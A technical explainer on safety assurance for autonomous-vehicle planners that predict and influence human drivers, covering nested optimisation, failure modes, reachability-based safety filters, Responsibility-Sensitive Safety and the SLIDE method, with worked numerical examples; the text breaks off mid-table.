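# Safety assurance for influence-aware driving planners

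## What an influence-aware driving planner is and how it can go wrong

The planner in an automated vehicle is the software that repeatedly chooses where the vehicle will be during the next few seconds. It scores candidate plans, each a path with a speed along it, for progress, comfort and safety, and passes the best one to the steering, motor and brakes. Scoring is hard because it depends on predicting what other people will do. Entering a junction, for example, may be harmless if an approaching driver slows down but end in a crash if the driver keeps going.

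An influence-aware planner (also called an interaction-aware controller) predicts how other road users would respond to each candidate plan and counts that response in the plan's score. Some other planners predict everyone's movements first and then fit a plan around that prediction. An influence-aware planner may edge into a junction because it predicts that another driver will brake, as human drivers do. This changes safety assurance, which is the work of showing that a system stays within acceptable risk. The safety of the vehicle under assessment, usually called the ego vehicle, now depends partly on whether a model of human behaviour is right.

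### Why passive prediction gets stuck

In this example, the ego vehicle's planned path crosses the path of a human-driven car at a junction. The paths overlap in a conflict area that measures 3.5 m along the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle is 5 m long and its front bumper is 6 m short of the area. The human-driven car is 25 m from the area and travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Both can brake firmly, at 5 m/s², and for now we assume that neither has any reaction delay.

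One candidate plan is to cross at a steady 5 m/s. The front bumper enters the area after 1.2 s, and the rear bumper leaves it after 2.9 s, having travelled 6 + 3.5 + 5 = 14.5 m. A planner with passive prediction assumes that the human car will continue at 10 m/s whatever the ego vehicle does, and so arrive after 2.5 s. Both cars would then be in the area for 0.4 s, so the planner rejects the plan and waits.

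When one car is coming, the ego vehicle waits a few seconds, but in dense traffic it can wait indefinitely. Suppose 5 m cars pass at 10 m/s, one every two seconds. This leaves a 15 m gap between cars, which passes in 1.5 s, but the ego vehicle needs the conflict area for 1.7 s, so it can never go. Because it never moves, other drivers have no reason to slow down, and the prediction that they will not slow down keeps coming true. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the familiar examples of cars that never get to merge on a highway and cars stuck at four-way stops. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, concede that treating other cars as moving obstacles is physically safe, but object that it makes the car defensive and hard for others to understand.

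### The nested optimisation

The alternative is to let the prediction depend on the plan. Write $x$ for the current positions and speeds, $u_E$ for a candidate ego plan, $u_H$ for what the human driver does over the same few seconds, and $R_E$ for the ego vehicle's reward, the number that the planner tries to make large. The planner then solves

$$u_E^* = \arg\max_{u_E} \; R_E\big(x,\, u_E,\, \hat u_H(x, u_E)\big)$$

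The response model $\hat u_H(x, u_E)$ takes a candidate ego plan $u_E$ and predicts what the other road user will do. The only formal difference under passive prediction is that the model, $\hat u_H(x)$, does not take $u_E$ as an input. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) divides influence planners in general into an optimiser and a model of the human, and notes that engineers can either learn the human model from data or program it by hand.

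Suppose the response model predicts that a driver at the junction who meets a car entering at 5 m/s will immediately decelerate at 1.5 m/s². The human-driven car is then predicted to be 2.3 m short of the area when the ego vehicle's rear clears it at 2.9 s. The plan that passive prediction ruled out now looks successful, even though nothing on the road has changed.

The optimisation becomes nested when the response model is itself an optimisation, in which the driver picks whatever serves the driver's own reward $R_H$:

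$$\hat u_H(x, u_E) = \arg\max_{u_H} \; R_H(x,\, u_E,\, u_H)$$

This is already a simplification. The driver and the vehicle influence each other, so the full problem is a two-player game, and Dragan gives three reasons for not solving it. Solving it takes too much computation. The game generally has many equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy), with no way to tell which one the person is using. People also don't drive by solving games. In the simpler model, the driver takes the ego vehicle's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game, and here the ego vehicle always leads.

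### The 2016 planner

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner built on this scheme that several later planners borrow from. In the first stage, which happens offline, a person drives in a simulator and an algorithm infers the driver's goals from the driving, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm represents these goals as a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as speed, lane position and distance to other cars. It finds the weights that make the demonstrated driving most probable, assuming that the probability of a manoeuvre grows exponentially with its reward.

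On the road the planner keeps those weights and searches for the best ego plan by following a gradient, that is, by nudging the plan in whatever direction raises the ego reward fastest:

$$\frac{dR_E}{du_E} = \frac{\partial R_E}{\partial u_E} + \frac{\partial R_E}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial \hat u_H}{\partial u_E}$$

The first term is ordinary planning. The second is the influence: how much a small change in the ego plan shifts the driver's response, times how much that shift is worth to the ego vehicle. Getting $\partial \hat u_H / \partial u_E$ takes a trick, because $\hat u_H$ is the output of another optimisation and has no formula. At the driver's best response the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

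$$\frac{\partial \hat u_H}{\partial u_E} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_E}$$

and the planner can compute everything on the right-hand side from the learned reward. It carries out only the first step of the resulting plan, observes what happened, and solves the problem again.

The planner's manoeuvres emerge from optimising a reward rather than being programmed individually. On their poster, Sadigh and colleagues contrast a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind with one that merges ahead and relies on the human to brake. Their planner also blocked two lanes to push a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Some of this behaviour was rewarded directly. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points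 out that the planner's reward in one scenario included the negative square of the human's speed, which rewards slowing the person down. But a plain reward for reaching a destination quickly can be enough to make the planner cut in. A driving simulator study suggested that real people also respond in the intended direction.

The same kind of search can produce less polite manoeuvres. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) tests an overtaking task with the ego vehicle starting behind a human-driven car in the same lane. With a short-horizon planner, the ego vehicle speeds up, brakes, and stays behind. With an added layer that plans further ahead, it tailgates until the human changes lane, and then overtakes.

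In the 2016 scheme, the planner gives its own true plan to the human model, as *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* observes, so the modelled driver is assumed to know from the first instant what the ego vehicle will do. The justification is that people can extrapolate well enough over a short horizon, but this is optimistic at the junction. A real driver there sees a car 6 m short of the conflict area, moving at 5 m/s, that might be about to cross or to stop.

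### Two later planners

Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, use a control barrier function to turn the desired effect on the driver from a reward into a constraint. An engineer chooses a quantity $h$ that is zero or more in every acceptable state, and the controller may only take actions that satisfy a condition such as $\dot h + p h \ge 0$, with $p$ positive. If $h$ is negative, it has to rise towards zero, and if it is positive, it may shrink only slowly. Engineers commonly use such functions for collision avoidance, with $h$ measuring a quantity such as the spare distance between cars. Chari and colleagues instead use $h$ to measure how well the human driver's behavior matches what the planner wants. To keep a following driver's speed $v_H$ below $v_{max}$, they set $h = v_{max} - v_H$.

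The ego vehicle has no pedal in the other car, so the method has to find where ego acceleration enters the driver's behaviour. The simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for how a driver accelerates and brakes behind the vehicle ahead:

$$f = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v_H}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a$ is the driver's maximum acceleration, $v_0$ is the driver's preferred speed, $s$ is the actual gap, and $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing. The first derivative of $h$ contains the driver's acceleration, $\dot h = -f$. The second also contains the ego vehicle's acceleration, because $f$ depends on the speed of the ego vehicle in front. Requiring a weighted sum of $h$, $\dot h$ and $\ddot h$ to stay at or above zero therefore sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's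 acceleration. When the driver is going too fast, this limit falls, so the ego vehicle slows, the gap shrinks, and the driver brakes according to the formula.

In 100 simulated trials with an aggressive follower, this reduced the follower's average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) compared with an ego vehicle that simply followed the traffic. The limits matter as much for assurance. Every human driver in the simulations obeys the IDM, and the controller knows the drivers' parameters apart from some added noise. In the formulation, other "background" cars hold a constant speed and react to nobody. Chari and colleagues also assume that some permissible action always satisfies the constraints. They credit barrier functions with guaranteeing safety, but here "safety" means that the influence goal holds, not that nobody crashes.

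*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) drops the assumption that the planner knows the driver's parameters in advance. In its main scenario, a human driver, again simulated with IDM, follows the ego vehicle on a two-lane highway, both at 20 m/s. The planner holds a probability for each of 30 possible desired speeds and alternates five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, in which it picks the actions that should most change its current estimate. After 50 s, the most probable value is 23.56 m/s, compared with a true value of 25 m/s. Watching alone gives 19.86 m/s, because a driver stuck behind the ego vehicle behaves just like one who is content to travel at that speed. If the estimate exceeds a cutoff of 23 m/s, the ego vehicle brakes to block the driver, who moves to the faster lane and speeds up by about 20 per cent.

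### Committing before the answer is in

All three planners re-solve their problem as new observations arrive, so they can change the plan if the driver isn't slowing as predicted. How well this protects against a wrong prediction depends on how much time is left to respond.

| Ego vehicle's steady speed | 5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 2.5 m | 0.4 m |
| Last moment to stop short of the conflict area | 0.7 s | 2.8 s |
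| Front bumper enters the area | 1.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Rear bumper clears the area | 2.9 s | 7.25 s |

The human car needs 10 m to stop, so its driver can start braking as late as 1.5 s and still stop short. At 5 m/s, the ego vehicle's last chance to abort comes at 0.7 s, which is 0.8 s before the driver has to show any sign of yielding. A driver who has done nothing by 0.7 s may therefore still be about to yield. Early signs don't help much either, because a driver who slows at 1.5 m/s² from the start, as the response model predicted, is only 0.37 m behind the constant-speed position by 0.7 s.

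At 2 m/s the order reverses. By 1.5 s the driver has either started to brake or can no longer stop short, and the ego vehicle has another 1.3 s to notice and stop. Stopping short is a backup manoeuvre, an action that keeps the ego vehicle out of a collision if others do not respond as predicted. Approaching slowly keeps that manoeuvre available until it is clear whether the driver will brake, much as the planner of Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. The slow approach takes longer and is probably less persuasive, since a crawling car gives the driver less reason to brake.

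The nested optimisation as written does not favour the slow approach. It scores each plan against the single response the model predicts for it, and given that response, the 5 m/s plan is quicker.

### Five ways to cause harm

The simplest failure is that the person does not respond. The driver may be looking at a phone, or may have priority and intend to use it. The human car then reaches the conflict area at 2.5 s, while the last 2 m of the ego vehicle are still inside. The ego vehicle may be able to accelerate out, but if it waits until 1.5 s to be sure the driver is not responding, it needs an immediate 4 m/s² and a clear exit, and it has no margin. This can happen even with a good response model, such as one that is right about 99 drivers in 100.

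A late response can be nearly as bad. The driver at the junction can avoid a collision without stopping, by arriving after the ego vehicle has gone, and full braking from about 1.6 s just achieves that. Suppose the ego vehicle's intention becomes clear at 0.7 s, when it can no longer stop, and the driver takes one second to react. Braking then begins at 1.7 s. The human car enters the area at 2.8 s, still doing about 4.5 m/s, and hits the last half metre of the ego vehicle. A planner would approve this plan if its response model correctly predicted that drivers yield but was wrong by a few tenths of a second about when.

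A driver who yields in time to avoid the ego vehicle may still be hit from behind. Suppose a second car is following 8 m behind the human car, also at 10 m/s, and its driver takes one second to react. If the first driver brakes fully to a stop, the second needs a gap of 10 m to stop safely, and so hits the first car at about 4.5 m/s. The ego vehicle crosses untouched. Gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² would have let all three vehicles through safely, so safety depends on how hard the first driver brakes as well as on whether that driver yields.

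Influence-aware planners are prone to leave out effects on drivers other than the one whose response they model. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) restricts each automated car to its influence on one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, because the nested optimisation takes so much computation. Chari and colleagues' background cars drive at constant speed, which has the same effect. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a penalty for inconvenience, but only for inconvenience to the human driver who responds. The planner's reward does not penalise a collision between two other cars unless someone adds a term for it.

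Harm can also build up slowly, as people learn to behave differently. Suppose a fleet uses the 2 m/s approach at the same junction for months. Regular drivers learn that the creeping car always stops if they hold their speed, so more of them hold it. A response model trained on the first month's traffic still predicts that they yield. While the planner only creeps, this error causes delay, but once the planner uses the same model to justify a 5 m/s entry, it causes a crash. Wang and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays constant, and leave learning how people adapt to future work. Estimating each driver's style during the encounter, as the probing planners do, accounts for differences between drivers, but it doesn't obviously account for how the fleet's own behaviour changes what drivers expect of the ego vehicle.

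Finally, searching for the highest-scoring plan favours plans whose scores the model overestimates, so the planner may choose a plan because the model is wrong about it. Suppose that in the recorded data, people rarely entered this junction at 5 m/s, and did so mostly when the approaching driver had already begun to slow or had waved them in. The model learns that drivers brake when a car enters at 5 m/s. This is accurate as a conditional prediction, which describes what others did in the recorded cases where the ego vehicle followed that path. But the planner needs an interventional prediction, which describes what others would do if the ego vehicle were made to follow that path, whatever they were doing at the time. If the driver has not waved or begun to slow, they may well not brake. Unlike a driver's inattention, which occurs by chance and at a rate an engineer can estimate, this error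 recurs whenever the same situation does, and the planner's search favours plans that rely on it.

Current learned planners show something close to this. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares methods on merging from an on-ramp in front of a car that may or may not yield. Three baseline planners whose predictions depended on the ego plan collided in 15 to 25 per cent of runs. With 20 runs each, that is three to five crashes per baseline, too few to rank them. The paper attributes the collisions to over-optimistic predictions that made the planners underestimate the risk. The paper's own method used the same safety measure as these baselines, and in a case where the other car refused to yield, it waited until the lane was safe. A fourth baseline, whose predictions did not depend on the ego plan, consistently overestimated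 the risk and drove too cautiously.

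## Proofs that hold whatever other drivers do

An engineer who doesn't trust the response model can keep it out of the safety argument. The planner still uses the model to choose manoeuvres, but a separate layer checks each choice against the worst that the other driver could do. This layer is a safety filter, which *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes as a method that monitors a robot's planned actions as it runs and modifies them if necessary. If the filter works, a wrong prediction about the other driver can make the drive slower or less comfortable but doesn't cause a crash. The difficulty is deciding which actions by the other driver the filter should guard against.

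### A game against the other driver

Many safety filters come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats an encounter as a game between two players. The ego vehicle picks its controls $u_E$ to keep the cars apart, and the other driver picks $u_H$ to bring them together. Write $x$ for the positions and speeds, as before, and $\ell(x)$ for the distance between the cars, which is negative if they overlap. The value function $V(x)$ is the smallest distance that the cars will ever reach from state $x$ if both sides play perfectly:

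$$V(x) = \max_{u_E}\,\min_{u_H}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell\big(x(t)\big)$$

Each side can react to the other throughout, so the maximum and minimum range over strategies rather than over fixed sequences of actions.

A single lane gives a game simple enough to solve by hand. The ego vehicle follows another car, both at 20 m/s. The lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at only 4 m/s², and for now the ego vehicle reacts instantly. The lead driver's most dangerous move is to brake fully, and the ego vehicle's best reply is to do the same. The lead car stops in 25 m and the ego vehicle in 50 m, so the gap shrinks by 25 m. If the gap starts at 40 m, $V$ is 15 m. If it starts at 20 m, $V$ is −5 m, and nothing the ego vehicle does can prevent a crash if the lead driver brakes fully. For a gap $s$ and other speeds,

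$$V = s + \frac{v_H^2}{2 \times 8} - \frac{v_E^2}{2 \times 4}$$

as long as this comes to less than the present gap.

The states with $V \le 0$ form the avoid set, from which the other driver can force a collision. From any state outside the set, the ego vehicle has a strategy that prevents a collision.

Real cars also steer, and then no such formula exists. A computer instead divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the collisions. It begins by setting $V$ equal to $\ell$ everywhere, then repeatedly updates each state by looking one time step ahead to the next state, $x^+$:

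$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u_E}\min_{u_H} V(x^+)\Big\}$$

The first pass finds the states from which the other driver can force a collision within one step, the second finds the states from which they can force one within two steps, and so on until the values stop changing. In continuous time, this becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. The values are computed offline, and the vehicle only looks them up on the road.

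The filter's override rule follows from how $V$ changes over time. If $f$ gives the rate of change of $x$, then $V$ changes at the rate $\nabla V \cdot f$, and the filter permits only the controls in the set

$$\Big\{u_E : \min_{u_H}\, \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x, u_E, u_H) \ge 0\Big\}$$

Under these controls, $V$ can't fall even if the other driver takes the most dangerous action available. In the single-lane example, with the lead car braking fully, $V$ changes at the rate $-v_E(1 + a_E/4)$, where $a_E$ is the ego vehicle's acceleration. This is negative unless the ego vehicle also brakes fully. A filter that always applied the rule would therefore brake fully behind any car, however far ahead.

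*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes this excessive caution and the usual remedy of activating the filter only near the edge of the avoid set. With a margin of 1 m, the planner in the example keeps full control until the gap falls to 26 m, when the filter brakes. If the lead car isn't actually braking, a tenth of a second of braking by the filter shortens the ego vehicle's stopping distance by 2 m, and the planner regains control.

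### A test with a full-size car

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) puts a filter of this kind underneath a planner that uses a probabilistic model of human driving. The task was traffic weaving, in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance, as when one is joining a highway and the other is leaving it.

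The planner produced a new path about three times a second, and a controller running at 100 Hz chose the steering and the drive or brake force that best followed it. Whenever $V$ fell to 0.05 m or less, the controller had to choose these from the permitted set. Earlier filters mostly switched to the single most evasive action at this point. Leung and colleagues argue that the permitted set often contains gentler actions, and that choosing among them lets the planner keep signalling its intentions, for example by nudging towards the other car.

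The avoid set is computed backwards because a forward calculation is too cautious. A forward calculation finds everywhere the other car could be in the next few seconds and keeps the ego vehicle's path out of that whole region, as if the ego vehicle had to commit to the path now. The backward calculation accounts for the ego vehicle's ability to watch the other car and swerve only if that car swerves. However, the backward calculation is slow. Even a simplified two-car game needs seven numbers to describe its state, and solving it on a grid of about ten million points took roughly 70 hours.

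The ego vehicle in the experiments was X1, a full-size test car that computers can steer, accelerate and brake. In most trials, the human-driven car was a virtual car that a person controlled with a joystick. X1 received its exact position, and both cars travelled at about 8 m/s. In others, the human-driven car was a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car that X1 tracked with lidar, and speeds were about 4 m/s. The human driver deliberately drove carelessly and swerved into X1's path.

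Leung and colleagues compared three controllers. One that only followed the planner's path did not react to the intrusion. One that switched to the most evasive action swerved far outside the lane. The combined controller braked and swerved less. They scored safety by how far $V$ fell below zero and for how long, and efficiency by the g-forces on the car. The combined controller was almost as safe as the switching one and almost as efficient as the path-following one. In a separate simulation, they replaced the game with the assumption that the human car would hold its current speed and heading. The human car then curved into the ego vehicle's lane, and the two collided.

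Avoiding the other car sometimes took X1 completely out of its lane, so Leung and colleagues added a virtual wall at the road's edge. Solving a second game for the wall worked badly in simulation because the filter acted only at the last moment and braked the car almost to a halt. An ordinary constraint on the controller's planned path looked further ahead and steered the car smoothly back onto the road.

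The theory guarantees that a car starting outside the avoid set stays outside it, but $V$ fell below zero in every case, on the track and in simulation. In one comparison it went from about 0.5 m to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second, which means the cars would overlap by 30 cm if both sides played optimally from there. X1 avoided the collision, but its own calculation showed that a hostile driver could have forced one from that position.

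Leung and colleagues mainly blame the model of their own car. Their calculation lets the steering jump to any angle instantly, whereas X1 needs about two seconds to steer from one extreme to the other. A larger safety margin would not solve this. $V$ is only about 0.5 m when the two cars are driving normally side by side, so a margin that large would push X1 out of its lane before the manoeuvre began. The model of the human car, by contrast, makes X1 too cautious. It lets the human car change the curvature of its path instantly, so a human driver who stays in lane but slightly off-centre can make X1 swerve. Fixing both models would add one or two dimensions to the game, which may make it too large to solve even offline.

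The implementation weakens the guarantee further. Grid points are 2.5 m apart along the road, while the margin that triggers the filter is 5 cm. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse grid may contribute to the error. Their controller also heavily penalises violations of the override rule instead of forbidding them, so that the optimiser can always return a solution.

The game also includes only one other car. In the earlier conference version, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), Leung and colleagues suggest handling several cars by solving the game for each pair and taking the lowest value. That would detect danger from any single car, but it wouldn't show that one action avoids them all, since swerving away from one car may mean swerving towards another.

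### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that absolute safety is impossible, because a car boxed in on a busy highway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, and a car that refused to enter such positions would have to stay in the parking lot. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), attempts to express the legal duty of care in equations. Its narrower aim is that the ego vehicle should never cause a collision, provided that other road users stay within assumptions that a careful driver could reasonably make.

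The best-known part of RSS is the minimum safe distance behind another car:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_E\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_E + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_E} - \frac{v_H^2}{2\,b_H}\right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the ego vehicle's response time and $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most it may accelerate during that time. After that, it brakes at $b_E$ or harder. The lead car brakes at $b_H$ at most. The brackets with the plus sign replace a negative result with zero. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², ego braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s²:

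| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Ego travel during the response time, at 20 m/s | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel if the ego vehicle is accelerating | 0.4 m |
| Ego braking distance from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
| Minus the lead car's stopping distance | −25.0 m |
| Minimum safe distance | 43.2 m |

This is the earlier single-lane game with a delay added. Allowing half a second of acceleration before braking raises the required gap from 25 m to about 43 m.

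The proof works by induction. As soon as the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the situation counts as dangerous, and the ego vehicle must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. By the definition of $d_{\min}$, no collision can happen before then. The next dangerous moment therefore also starts from a safe gap, so the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

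The induction fails if the lead car brakes harder than the formula allows. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m rather than 25 m. An ego vehicle that kept the minimum gap and then responded as slowly and weakly as the rules permit would hit it at 6.3 m/s. An engineer can raise the assumed limit, but the gap grows. With no limit at all, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were already stationary, and the gap becomes 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent normal traffic flow, and that regulators should set the values. (The standard IEEE 2846 deals with which assumptions a safety model should make.)

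For oncoming cars, the proof relies much more on the other driver. With the same numbers, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², each needs 68 m to stop, so the safe distance is 136 m. If the other driver never brakes, the ego vehicle can stop completely and still be in a head-on crash, for which the other driver is responsible under RSS.

RSS is designed to allow some influence on other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that the ego vehicle may never make anyone else change their motion, but reject it because it would block traffic. One of their rules is that "right-of-way is given, not taken", but a car without priority may still merge into a junction if the car with priority can stop in time. At the junction in the previous section, a driver 25 m away with a one-second reaction time can stop in 20 m, so the entry passes this test. If the driver might first accelerate at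 3 m/s² for that second, the stopping distance rises to 28 m and the entry fails. The test does not establish in either case that the driver will stop.

A driver who is looking at a phone may not respond as RSS assumes. RSS then requires the ego vehicle to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another collision. It chooses that action by assuming that the other driver carries on as before, and no theorem guarantees that a suitable action exists. The proof also doesn't rule out a rear-end crash between two other cars when the ego vehicle makes the one in front brake. RSS holds the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance.

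*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that even the physical quantities are hard to determine. A lead car can decelerate harder than the assumed limit if it has better tyres or brakes, or if it hits a fallen boulder. The ego vehicle's brakes may be wet or worn. At 25 m/s, the safe distance is about 40 m if the ego vehicle can brake at 0.6 g or more and the lead car brakes at 1 g or less. If the ego vehicle is on ice and the lead car has good grip, the safe distance is 727 m, which is impractical to keep at all times.

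Koopman and colleagues also found cases where the original formula allows a crash. Its derivation assumes that the lead car brakes harder than the ego vehicle, so the cars are closest when both have stopped. If the ego vehicle has the better brakes, they can collide before then. If the two braking rates in the example above are swapped, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the ego vehicle closes on the lead car by about 2.4 m before its stronger braking takes effect. The paper, which Intel funded while running RSS in its own test fleet, corrects the formula for such cases.

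For the uncertain values, it proposes dividing the operational design domain (the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself) into many small regions, such as dry level road or icy hills, with firm limits on braking in each. RSS can then prove safety within a region, but whether the vehicle has identified its region correctly remains a matter of probability. This division makes the proof more useful and shifts the weak point to identifying the region, which engineers can test.

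### SLIDE and the backup control

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) reintroduces the response model into the game. Its method, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), lets a robot influence a person only while the robot still has a backup manoeuvre (a "safety backup control").

It uses a reach-avoid game, in which the robot has to reach a goal as well as avoid a collision. A function $l(x)$ is zero or less at the goal, and another function $g(x)$ is positive in a collision. Low values are now good for the robot:

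$$V(x) = \max\Big\{g(x),\; \min\big\{l(x),\; \min_{u_E}\max_{u_H} V(x^+)\big\}\Big\}$$

The innermost term is the value of the best next state that the robot can guarantee against the person's worst action. Under the middle minimum, a robot already at the goal counts as having succeeded, but under the outer maximum, a robot in a collision counts as having failed even if it is at the goal. If $V \le 0$, the robot can reach its goal without colliding, whatever the person does.

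The methods so far assume the person can do anything physically possible. SLIDE narrows this with a learned model that predicts several kinds of human response to the robot's planned motion, each with a probability. It discards the unlikely responses and finds the lowest and highest control values in those that remain. The imagined opponent is still hostile, but can only use values within this range.

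This range changes as the robot observes more, so the game needs a larger state. SLIDE combines the physical state with a belief state, made up of the predicted responses and their current probabilities. The robot can then consider that a move now may soon reveal the person's intentions, while it can still choose another goal. The combined state has 39 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so Pandya and colleagues approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, training a robot policy and an adversary policy against each other.

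The SLIDE experiments used a simulated manipulation task, not driving. Two robot arms, one standing in for a person, reach for mugs and bottles on a table without colliding. The simulated person tries to take a different kind of object than the robot does, and changes goal when the robot seems to be reaching for the same kind.

There were three baselines with some form of safety control. The robust baseline plays against a person who can do anything physically possible. The marginal baseline limits the person using predictions that ignore the robot's plan. The Safe Set Algorithm is a simpler, hand-tuned safety layer. Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 random trials for each method, and also tested a robot with no safety control:

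| Method | Collisions | Reached a goal | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Safe Set Algorithm | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Robust | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Marginal | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE's advantage is speed. It had 19 collisions and the robust baseline had 14, but these counts are too small to show that SLIDE is less safe. The Safe Set Algorithm is a weak comparison because its hand-tuned settings sometimes required more force than the arms could produce.

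For assurance, the robust baseline's 14 collisions matter most. An exact solution to that game would never lead to a collision from a state where the robot could win. Some of the random starts may have been unwinnable, but any other collisions come from the learned approximation. So neither this baseline nor SLIDE has a proof in the sense that RSS does. Pandya and colleagues suggest, as future work, checking the value function after it has been learned.

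They also tested SLIDE with people unlike those in the training data. Against a stubborn person who never changed goal, it collided in 1.8 per cent of trials, no worse than before. The prediction model gave that behaviour some probability, so the imagined opponent was already allowed to act that way. Against a person who always went for whichever goal the robot seemed to be pursuing, the collision rate about doubled, to 3.8 per cent. This person sometimes acted outside the predicted range.

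The extra speed comes from narrowing that range, and knowing the robot's plan narrowed it most when the simulated person was not responding to anything. Each human control could vary by at most 20 units. On average, the marginal model narrowed this to about 12.5, and the model that used the robot's plan narrowed it to about 8. But around the moments when the person was changing goal, the two ranges were nearly the same, at about 14 and 13.

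*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) applies a similar belief-based filter to a simulated vehicle and a crossing pedestrian. Against a hostile pedestrian, a learned filter used for comparison, which considers only positions and speeds, kept the two safe in 77.7 per cent of trials and completed the task in 37.6 per cent. The hostile pedestrian learned to deceive the belief-based filter by moving in ways that kept the vehicle unsure of the pedestrian's intentions. According to the paper, the belief-based filter is guaranteed to be safe against any opponent if its value function is exact and the opponent's action always falls within the inferred range.

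### How much the proofs can carry

Under worst-case reasoning, the ego vehicle can still influence other drivers. It can creep towards a junction or nudge towards a lane line, and they may well respond. But it can't go beyond the point where avoiding a crash depends on their response. In dense traffic, this limit rules out most of the influence that makes an influence-aware planner useful.

Every method here therefore assumes limits on what the other driver can do, and some of these limits are easier to check than others. Leung and colleagues give the human car the same power, steering and friction limits as the ego vehicle. Engineers can compare these limits with real vehicles, and they don't depend on the other driver's goodwill. But if the other car is faster than the ego vehicle, the avoid set may grow without bound as the time horizon lengthens, so the guarantee has to end at a fixed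 time.

RSS permits more because it makes stronger assumptions about other drivers, including that those with priority will brake when they can. But its limits are fixed numbers that a regulator can publish and compare with recorded braking. A safety case (the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for its stated use) could combine the proof with an estimate of how often drivers go outside those limits. That estimate would have to come from encounters with the planner, since a car that cuts in more often will meet more drivers who brake late or not at all.

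SLIDE's limits come from a response model and change from moment to moment, so there is no fixed number to check. Showing that the model is right on average isn't enough, because training, like the planner's search for high-scoring plans, favours situations where the model's errors help the robot. Here, the error is too narrow a predicted range for the imagined opponent.

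## Guarantees that depend on a model of human behaviour

SLIDE moves faster by ignoring responses that its model rates as unlikely, so its protection depends on how accurate that model is. To limit the harm from a wrong model, the vehicle can compare the driver's actions with the model's predictions during an encounter, and guard against more actions when the two disagree. Engineers can also measure how large the model's errors usually are before deployment and make the planner leave that much extra room. Either way, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability or for as long as the human model remains valid.

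### Confidence-aware models

Like the 2016 planner, many response models assume that an action's probability grows exponentially with its value to the driver. If an action $u_H$ is worth $R_H(u_H)$ to the driver, its probability is

$$P(u_H \mid \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_H(u_H)}}{\sum_{u} e^{\beta R_H(u)}}$$

The number $\beta$ originally described how rational the person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) instead treats it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, since a person whose goal is missing from the model looks irrational to the robot.

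Suppose that the approaching driver at the junction can brake, hold speed or accelerate, and that the model gives these actions values of 1, 0.5 and 0:

| $\beta$ | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
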